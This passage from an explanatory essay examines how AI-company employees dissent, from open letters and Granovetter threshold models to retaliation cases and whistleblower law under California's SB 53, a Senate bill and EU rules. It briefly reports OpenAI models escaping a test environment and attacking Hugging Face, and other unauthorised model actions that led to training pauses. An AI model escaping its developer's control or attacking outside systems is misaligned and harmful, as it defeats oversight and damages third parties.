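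Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must update the person who made a report every month and its directors every quarter. The law mainly covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so Judith's conversations would not have been covered even at a large company.

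The compliance staff or lawyers who handle a report usually ask whether somebody broke a law or a company rule. That suits an engineer who has seen a colleague falsify a test, but does little for one who thinks the rule itself is too weak or that the company should not be building the system at all. An investigator can close that engineer's case honestly and correctly without anything changing. AIWI's interviews suggested that many employees never file a report because they don't know how their company's reporting system works.

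Clear procedures also matter to people who raise concerns every day. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and two other oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that staff had been free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, but that employees no longer know what is allowed. They ask for well-defined procedures to replace norms that a company can change without notice.

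### Refusing the work

An employee who openly refuses a task forces a manager to reassign it, punish the employee or drop it. In June 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. The company postponed the feature, according to press reports at the time.

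The garment-factory team that Widder and Nafus describe also withheld its work, but quietly, by giving the project low priority. Google's managers, by contrast, knew what the nine engineers objected to. The nine were influential and hard to replace, which gave them power out of proportion to their number. Where many people can do the job, the manager finds someone else and the refusal has no further effect.

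### How workers turn to collective action

The nine engineers appear in Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, who collected reports of more than 300 collective actions in the technology industry from 2010 to 2020. They built a model of how workplaces handle harm from the 25 that involved AI, most of them in the United States. The model has three steps:

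1. **Identification.** A worker notices a harm in the course of the job, or an ethics specialist finds it in an audit.
2. **Governance decision.** Managers decide whether an existing rule or framework covers the harm, sometimes after consulting the specialists.
3. **Response.** If everyone agrees, specialists prescribe a remedy and workers carry it out, for example by relabelling data. If they don't, the workers may blow the whistle or act together.

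Workers can use collective action to challenge what happened at any step. British Uber drivers thought that the company's software was dismissing people unfairly, but Uber did not recognise this as a harm when they complained individually. They combined more than a thousand cases in a Dutch lawsuit, which reopened the question of whether there was a harm. Ten of the 25 actions opposed particular contracts, where managers had to weigh revenue against their employees' ethical standards. An ethics specialist whom managers overrule is in the same position as any other employee. Google's Ethical AI team, for example, sent the company's chief executive a list of demands in December 2020.

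Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also sort the reasons workers give for having a say. Some are subject to the harm themselves, like the Uber drivers. Others claim a right to decide what happens to the product of their labour, which was the usual argument against military contracts. Still others say they know the system better than anyone else because they work closely with it. Google employees combined the last two reasons in April 2026, when they wrote to their chief executive that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" (quoted in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*).

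The archive contains only actions reported in the news, mostly in English, so it leaves out concerns that companies settled quietly and protests that collapsed before journalists heard of them. It is evidence of what workers do when ordinary channels fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why a protest can depend on one person

Nineteen of the 25 actions involved an open letter. Signing one is much safer when many others sign, so each person's decision depends on what others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such situations in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 is willing to sign first, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have signed.

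Suppose a company has 100 employees with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 signs the letter. The one with a threshold of 1 sees that name and adds her own. Two names are enough for the next person, and this continues until all 100 have signed.

If the employee whose threshold was 1 were slightly more cautious and needed to see two names before signing, the letter would end with one signature. The first employee would still sign, but nobody would be willing to be second. The average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

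Let F(x) be the number of employees whose threshold is x or lower. When x names are visible, F(x) people are willing to sign, so the letter keeps gaining signatures as long as F(x) is larger than x. In the first company, F(x) is x + 1 until everyone has signed, but in the second, F(1) = 1, so the letter stops at one signature.

The two workforces are almost identical, but an executive would see a workforce in revolt at the first company and a single discontented employee at the second. Executives at either company would therefore be wrong to infer their employees' opinions from how many of them dissent.

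Employees can make the same mistake about each other. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject something but believe that most of the others accept it. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the typical student was. In the second company, each silent employee knows that she is waiting for others to sign, but she may take her colleagues' silence for contentment. If she does, she will probably be even more reluctant to go first.

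### Publishing names only when enough people have signed

The organisers of the failed letter could try again by collecting names in confidence and promising to publish them only if at least 50 people sign. An employee with a threshold of 49 or lower can then sign safely, because her name will appear with at least 49 others or not at all. Exactly 50 employees in the second company have thresholds that low, so the organisers publish the names. The employee with a threshold of 50 then signs, followed by everyone else. The letter gets 100 signatures instead of one, although nobody's opinion or courage has changed.

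Everyone has to trust the organisers to check that signers work at the company and to keep the list from leaking. Letters that allow anonymous signatures offer similar protection, but a hesitant colleague is less encouraged by the number of signers than by the name of someone she respects.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used an open letter to show one another where they stood. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow wider military use of their models, and Anthropic had refused. According to the letter, quoted by Reece (2026), the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The Decoder reported nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google. The total had passed 450 when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, with about half of the signers named, and it later came close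 to 900, according to Fortune (2026). This growth fits a threshold model, but the dispute was also front-page news, and many people may have signed because they had just heard of the letter.

### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deals of 2026

In 2018, Google employees won the best-known of these protests, against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 5,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google end its involvement, and several resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

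The table lists the main protests over military and government work, and one over Google's choice of ethics advisers. The figures up to 2020 are from Nedzhvetskaya and Tan.

| Date | Company | Demand | Signers or participants | What the company did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018 | Google | End work on Project Maven | About 5,000 | Let the contract lapse |
| July 2018 | Microsoft | Cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency | 500 employees, among more than 300,000 signers | Kept the contract |
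| October 2018 | Microsoft | Don't bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract | Unknown | Bid and won, though the Pentagon later cancelled the project |
| February 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel a $479 million contract for army headsets | 290 | Kept the contract |
| April 2019 | Google | Remove the head of a right-wing think tank from its AI ethics council | 2,556, including outside supporters | Dissolved the council |
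| June 2020 | Microsoft | Cancel contracts with Seattle's police | 250 | Ignored the demand, but stopped selling facial recognition to US police |
| April 2024 | Google | Drop a cloud contract with the Israeli government | Dozens, in office sit-ins | Kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance at home or for killing without human oversight | Nearly 900 | Both signed deals allowing any lawful use; OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its own |
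| April 2026 | Google | Refuse classified military work | More than 580 at first, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal |

Google gave in to two letters with thousands of signatures, and most of the protests that failed were smaller. But in December 2020, 2,695 people signed a letter protesting Google's removal of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, and she did not get her job back. Giving in to the two letters also cost Google little, since Maven was a small contract for a company of its size and dissolving an unpaid council cost nothing.

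Staff dissent is rarely the only reason a company changes what it does. Microsoft restricted facial recognition in the same weeks as Amazon and IBM, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after more than a year of staff protests, but the immediate cause was a newspaper investigation into the surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. OpenAI faced both staff dissent and a customer boycott before it promised to renegotiate.

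The victory over Maven did not last. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified networks, which are air-gapped, like the systems the nine engineers had refused to help build. Employees argued in a letter that Google would be unable to see how anyone used its models there. More than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

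Google went ahead with the Pentagon deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. The contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, publicly called it shameful.

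Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, thinks staff have lost much of their influence since then. Layoffs have made employees easier to threaten. She also says Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In Granovetter's terms, layoffs raise people's thresholds, and closing the mailing lists hides the names of colleagues whose support might have persuaded them. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the 2026 letter. Google could also point out that its rivals had accepted similar terms, and that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing.

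### The July 2026 letter

The largest recent letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had the support of company leaders. It was signed by employees of leading AI companies who fear that AI could soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They want the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such research. These tools might include ways for each company to verify that its rivals had slowed down. The letter appeared on 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face.

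A copy of the list from that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number of names on the first day suggests that the organisers had collected most of them in advance, so that nobody had to be the first to sign in public. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge, the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, means that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too.

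The letter is an odd case of dissent. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed it. A junior researcher at Anthropic took little risk by agreeing with Amodei, and may even have felt some pressure to sign. The signers also asked nothing of their employers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

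The argument for asking the government to act was that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the comparison is right, it made sense for staff to appeal to the government, which could bind every company at once. But companies can also use the argument to justify continuing as before until a government acts, even though they could take some steps on their own, such as letting outside inspectors verify their training runs.

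### Agreeing with the critic and staying

In September 2026 two senior researchers at Anthropic went further than the letter. Stanciuc reported that Evan Hubinger, replying to Jacob Coxon's resignation, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it was not clearly on track to solve the problem his own team works on, which is how to align AI systems far more capable than people.

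Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on overseeing AI models, also responded to Coxon, in a personal capacity. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

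Anthropic's leaders learned little from these statements, but junior colleagues may have learned a good deal. An engineer who thought her fears marked her as an alarmist now knew that two team leaders shared them. Outsiders also learned that Coxon's opinion was not just one departing employee's grievance. Hubinger and Coxon had both signed the July letter, so they agreed about the danger, but they disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic. Stanciuc sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone believes that stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least.

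At this last stage, employees address the public, and no member of the public can delay a release. A statement affects what the company does only if it persuades a regulator, a customer, an investor or enough colleagues to act. Neither Hubinger nor Marks named a decision that Anthropic should reverse.

### Whether tolerated dissent changes anything

Open disagreement can be a sign of a healthy company. If a team leader can publish a view like Hubinger's and keep his job, his colleagues have less reason to hide bad news, and executives can't easily claim that nobody warned them. Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clause shows that not every company allows this much. Dissent sometimes has effects. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to the growing concern. OpenAI staff also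 forced the company's president to back down in an internal dispute, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

An institution can also tolerate dissent without acting on it, as the US government did during the Vietnam War. George Ball, a senior US official, argued against escalation. James Thomson, who had worked in the same administration, later described how it made Ball its official devil's advocate. This allowed Ball to feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues to feel that they had heard the other side, while the war continued. Hirschman discussed the case in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* and pointed out that a dissenter with a predictable position is easy to discount.

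A well-known worrier at an AI company could end up in Ball's position. Such a person's presence may also make the company look candid and help it recruit people who care about safety. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, complains more broadly that the industry's public letters point towards the same future even when they seem to contradict each other. This criticism fits the July letter in one respect, since its signers did not ask whether private companies should be building such systems at all.

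A company's later actions are better evidence of the effect of dissent than its tolerance of dissent. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the July letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This broke no promise, because the signers had asked for tools, not a slowdown, but it shows how little the letter itself restrained anyone.

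The kind of dissent a company tolerates also matters. Anthropic's executives say themselves that AI is dangerous, so they lose little by tolerating an employee who agrees. An employee who publicly opposes a particular contract or release is asking the company to give up money, and judging by the record since Maven, companies with large sums at stake usually refuse. Hubinger's case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an engineer who campaigned against its next model. The healthy interpretation is more convincing about what leaders and the public get to hear, but the sceptical interpretation better explains what companies decide.

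Even general support for slowing down may protect an employee less than it seems to. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing" according to Korbak and colleagues, was one of the three researchers the company dismissed that month for what it called a breach of trust.

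## What dissent costs and what protects it

Dismissal is easy to see, as when OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues, but other penalties are less obvious. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide to California law, counts demotion, cuts in pay or hours, harassment and reassignment to undesirable roles as retaliation. A manager can also stop inviting a critic to planning meetings or delay her promotion for a year. Either decision could have an innocent explanation, and she may never learn the real reason. Ethics staff are especially exposed to such penalties because their job is to raise problems, and Ali and colleagues found that these staff often bore the risk as individuals.

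A dismissed employee loses her unvested shares, and the company may sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she talks publicly about what she saw. Finding similar work can also be hard, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and their staff know one another.

The strain can also damage people's health. In a 2019 study of 27 Dutch whistleblowers by Peter van der Velden and colleagues, about 85% had severe anxiety, depression, distrust, sleeping problems or similar symptoms, far more than in the general population. But the sample was very small, and people whose cases went badly may have been more willing to take part.

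### How common retaliation is

The best-known figures on retaliation against whistleblowers come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and were named, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

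Surveys of ordinary workers give lower but less consistent figures. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research organisation, found that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and 22% in 2013. Retaliation is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in the survey or in what people call retaliation. In 2024, the Institute of Business Ethics in London put the figure at 46% across 16 countries.

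These numbers apply only roughly to AI companies. The fraud study leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, because such cases rarely become scandals. People who have committed fraud also have more to hide than a manager who disagrees about a safety test. AI researchers can find new jobs unusually easily, but they have more to lose in shares. They also often warn about harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a catastrophe, and may never be able to prove they were right the way an accountant who reports fraud eventually can by pointing to the missing money.

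Dyck and colleagues also found that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. In American health care, where a whistleblower can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. A warning about an unsafe model usually recovers no money, so this kind of reward would not help an employee who gives one.

### Gebru, Mitchell and a research paper

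Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, whose work included studying the harms of the company's technology. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper about large language models, the kind of system behind today's chat assistants. They warned that training these models is expensive and harms the environment, and that the models can pick up racist and sexist language from huge collections of text. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

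That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her name off it. She replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how they had decided, and that otherwise she would agree on a leaving date after her holiday. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising Google's treatment of minority staff and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation immediately, and said parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

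Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but she says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He said that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased, and "didn't meet our bar for publication". *An AI ethics ‘David and Goliath’* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gebru called the company's reasons a smokescreen for stifling criticism. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

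Google's account has some basis, because Gebru had offered to leave on certain conditions. But Google could have asked for a better literature review, and instead it asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for names to be removed from it. An academic conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021.

Mitchell, Gebru's co-author, publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of it. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her a month later. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential business documents and private data about other employees out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

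Both accounts of Mitchell's conduct could be true. An employee who suspects retaliation needs documents to prove it, but collecting them may give the company a legitimate reason to dismiss her. She would avoid that risk if a lawyer or regulator could demand the documents instead.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised among staff. The company later changed how it handled research reviews and some departures, but it did not publish the findings of its internal inquiry. Gebru and Mitchell both stayed in the field, Gebru at a research institute she founded and Mitchell at Hugging Face. Less famous colleagues may have drawn a harsher lesson from what happened. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise earlier protests at Google, described the company's message to critical researchers as "We're not going to tolerate it."

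### Vested shares in exchange for silence

Gebru and Mitchell could at least speak freely after they left. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would act responsibly, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. He refused, although he risked losing vested shares, which he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the value of the shares at nearly $2 million.

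Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, days after two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI had announced their departures. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling them, but said that he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Piper then reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees only a week to sign, and that company documents containing such powers bore Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, although they governed most of what some former employees owned.

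Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It dropped the promise not to criticise the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees who had already made it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. They still had to protect confidential information.

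OpenAI's statement that it had never taken anyone's shares may well be true, but it would have had no need to take them if the threat alone kept former employees quiet. Nobody can count the criticisms they withheld.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Some signed anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked AI companies to commit to four things:

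- not to ban criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares
- to provide an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee. The last request was the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that the company's channels had failed.

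### Dangerous but legal

The signers had to ask for voluntary commitments because American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Congress wrote several of these protections after financial scandals such as the collapse of Enron, where staff had crimes to report. An AI company, however, could usually release a model after hurried testing without breaking any law, and none of the warnings in Gebru and Mitchell's paper concerned an illegal act by Google.

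Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. A federal statute protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only if they work for the government.

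Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who discloses a company's test results to warn of a danger that breaks no law can't be sure the exception covers her.

New York's law is broader: it covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. In September 2026, the state's attorney general urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). However, most leading American AI companies are based in California, where the general whistleblower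 law covers only employees who report violations.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 narrows this gap in two ways. The first is indirect. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and any employee who reasonably believes this has happened is protected when reporting it. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research institute LawAI describes this widening of what staff can report as the law's major success.

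SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

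The danger must also meet the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

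A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out doesn't count, however large it is, and neither does a product that might harm thousands of people one at a time.

Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack models in search of faults. Reports are protected if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not if they go to a journalist.

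Proving retaliation is often the hardest part of a case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would not have covered a concern like hers unless it involved a violation of law. When SB 53 does apply, an employee need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

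An employee who wins can recover damages and lawyers' fees. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating, and according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the order stays in force during an appeal. The state's penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation, which is about eleven minutes of revenue for a company at the large-developer threshold of $500 million a year.

The law also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. An exit agreement like OpenAI's therefore could not stop them from reporting to the attorney general. A promise not to criticise the company in the press might still be enforceable.

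SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as meeting this condition, and only OpenAI as also having enough revenue to count as a large developer. The agencies that receive employees' reports may also be unable to act on them. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so a company could still release a model even if the employee who raised concerns about it was right and fully protected.

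### Bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security from AI, without requiring a violation of law or a minimum number of deaths. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, staff could take such a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. It doesn't offer the same protection to someone who goes straight to the press.

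Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the bill in May 2025, but it was still in committee in June 2026. That month two of them, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, who want even stronger protection, say the amendment also covers contractors. In October the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, was still campaigning for the original bill.

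Other federal proposals could weaken California's existing protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws. It would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect laws such as California's SB 53 most. A researcher in California might then gain protection for reporting federal violations but lose it for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

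The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws alone, probably including California's ordinary whistleblower law. But employees could no longer use that law to report a company for violating its safety framework if the state could not require companies to follow one. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws.

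President Trump has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules displace some of them. Critics say neither the president nor the commission has this power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws were not statutes as of 29 November 2026. SB 53 therefore remains in force, but an employee deciding whether to rely on it has to consider how long it will last.

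### The European Union

EU law protects a wider range of people. A 2019 directive covers whistleblowers who are employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers or job applicants, and it also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation. SB 53 does not cover relatives, which LawAI thinks could discourage whistleblowers in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

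Since 2 August 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission opened an anonymous tool for reporting such breaches in November 2025. A report must still concern a breach, but the directive's definition includes conduct that is technically legal yet defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A dangerous shortcut in testing is therefore more likely to count as a breach in Europe than in most of the United States.

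Employees can report a problem straight to a public authority. They are also protected if they go to the press after reporting the problem and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They don't have to report it first if the danger to the public is imminent, or if an authority is likely to retaliate or ignore them.

The directive's protection has gaps. It doesn't cover dangers that fall outside EU rules, and each country decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. National laws also set the remedies, so a researcher in Paris may receive different compensation from one in Dublin. The directive would probably be of little use to someone working in San Francisco under a Californian contract, even if her company sells its model in Europe.

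### A shortened safety test

Suppose Ruth is a researcher at a large AI company in San Francisco. Her team has two weeks to test whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. After four days, a rival releases a model. Ruth's manager stops the test, and the company announces that it will release its own model the following Monday. Ruth wants to tell the authorities.

The table shows how she would probably fare under SB 53, under the Senate bill if it became law, and under EU rules if she worked in Europe.

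| Ruth's situation | SB 53 | Senate bill | EU rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company's published framework promises the full two weeks | Protected, because breaking the framework is illegal | Protected if she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Probably protected, if the shortcut breaches the AI Act |
| The framework sets no length, but the model has already given dangerous help | Protected if she is a covered employee | Protected | Probably protected |
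| The framework sets no length, and the four days showed nothing alarming | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Uncertain |
| The test concerned whether the model encourages suicidal users | Not protected unless the company broke a law | Possibly protected | Possibly protected |
| She is a contractor | Not protected | Protected under the defence-bill amendment | Protected |
| She goes to a newspaper first | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only in special cases, such as imminent danger |

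The third row may be the most common situation. Ruth knows that the company cancelled the test, but not whether the model is dangerous. Laws that require evidence of a specific danger fit her case badly, because the test was supposed to provide that evidence. SB 53 protects her best if the company made a precise promise in its framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague.

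Her position improves if the company states in a published report that it tested the model fully. She could then report a false statement about catastrophic risk, regardless of any rule in the framework about the length of the test.

Ruth takes a risk even where the law protects her. A court may rule two years later that her dismissal was illegal, but she will have spent those years without the job, and winning won't make her old colleagues trust her again.

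### What companies need to protect

Ruth may be mistaken. Perhaps a second team finished the test on another system, or the first four days answered the question and made the other ten unnecessary. An employee who sees only part of a project can misread a sensible decision, and a public accusation can damage the company before anyone checks it. Managers also need to be able to dismiss people for genuine misconduct, including people who recently complained.

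AI companies also have good reasons to keep some secrets. Rivals would pay a lot for details of how a leading model was trained, and some information is dangerous in itself. If Ruth published the questions and answers from her test to prove her point, she might help the kind of attacker she was worried about. A company can reasonably object to that even if everything she says about the shortened test is true.

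These are good reasons for controlling where information goes, but they don't justify silence towards a regulator who can keep it confidential. OpenAI's exit agreements went much further than was needed to protect secrets, because they also banned criticism based on public information. The possibility that an employee is mistaken also doesn't justify punishing honest mistakes. SB 53 and the Senate bill protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if an investigation later proves them wrong.

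Outside auditors could check a concern like Ruth's without publishing it. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire licensed auditors and show them unredacted material, although the companies could set reasonable security rules and limit access to protect trade secrets. An auditor could then use the test logs to find out whether another team had finished the work. But limits on access could keep the auditor from seeing the file that matters, so somebody independent should settle disputes about them.

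### Proposals from practitioners

Ryan and colleagues held three online workshops in the summer of 2021 to explore how to reduce such conflicts. The 19 participants worked on AI in fields such as cybersecurity, media and healthcare. Two described leaving jobs over ethical concerns. One said his company had been building its business on "the ignorance of our customers". The other had spent about six months trying to persuade an employer to stop relying on flawed research. Both thought the companies could have kept them by listening.

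Ryan and colleagues recommend that companies have ethics officers and committees, and a way for staff at every level to escalate concerns. They also want support outside companies, including independent ombudsmen to investigate complaints, national or international AI ethics bodies, and organisations that help whistleblowers inform the public. They warn employees against acting only on their own moral views, because an engineer's values may differ from those of the society that will use the product. Engineers should therefore discuss a decision with others instead of imposing it.

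An ombudsman could help with Ruth's third situation, where she has a reasonable suspicion but no evidence of danger. She could ask for a confidential check without accusing anyone of a crime, and the company could explain itself without making secrets public. If the ombudsman found that a second team had finished the test, that would settle the matter.

The workshops did not test any of these proposals, and most participants came from the researchers' own contacts. An ombudsman would also need legal access to company records and enough technical staff to understand them within days, because Ruth's company plans to release the model on Monday. If he can only make recommendations, the company may release the model anyway.

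## Resigning in protest and what follows

If Ruth's company releases its model on the Monday without finishing the test, she can still resign. The effect depends on what she says and where she goes next. Hirschman thought that management learns from exit only that something is wrong. That holds for an employee who leaves without saying why, but one who publishes her reasons combines exit with voice.

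### Where people go and what they say

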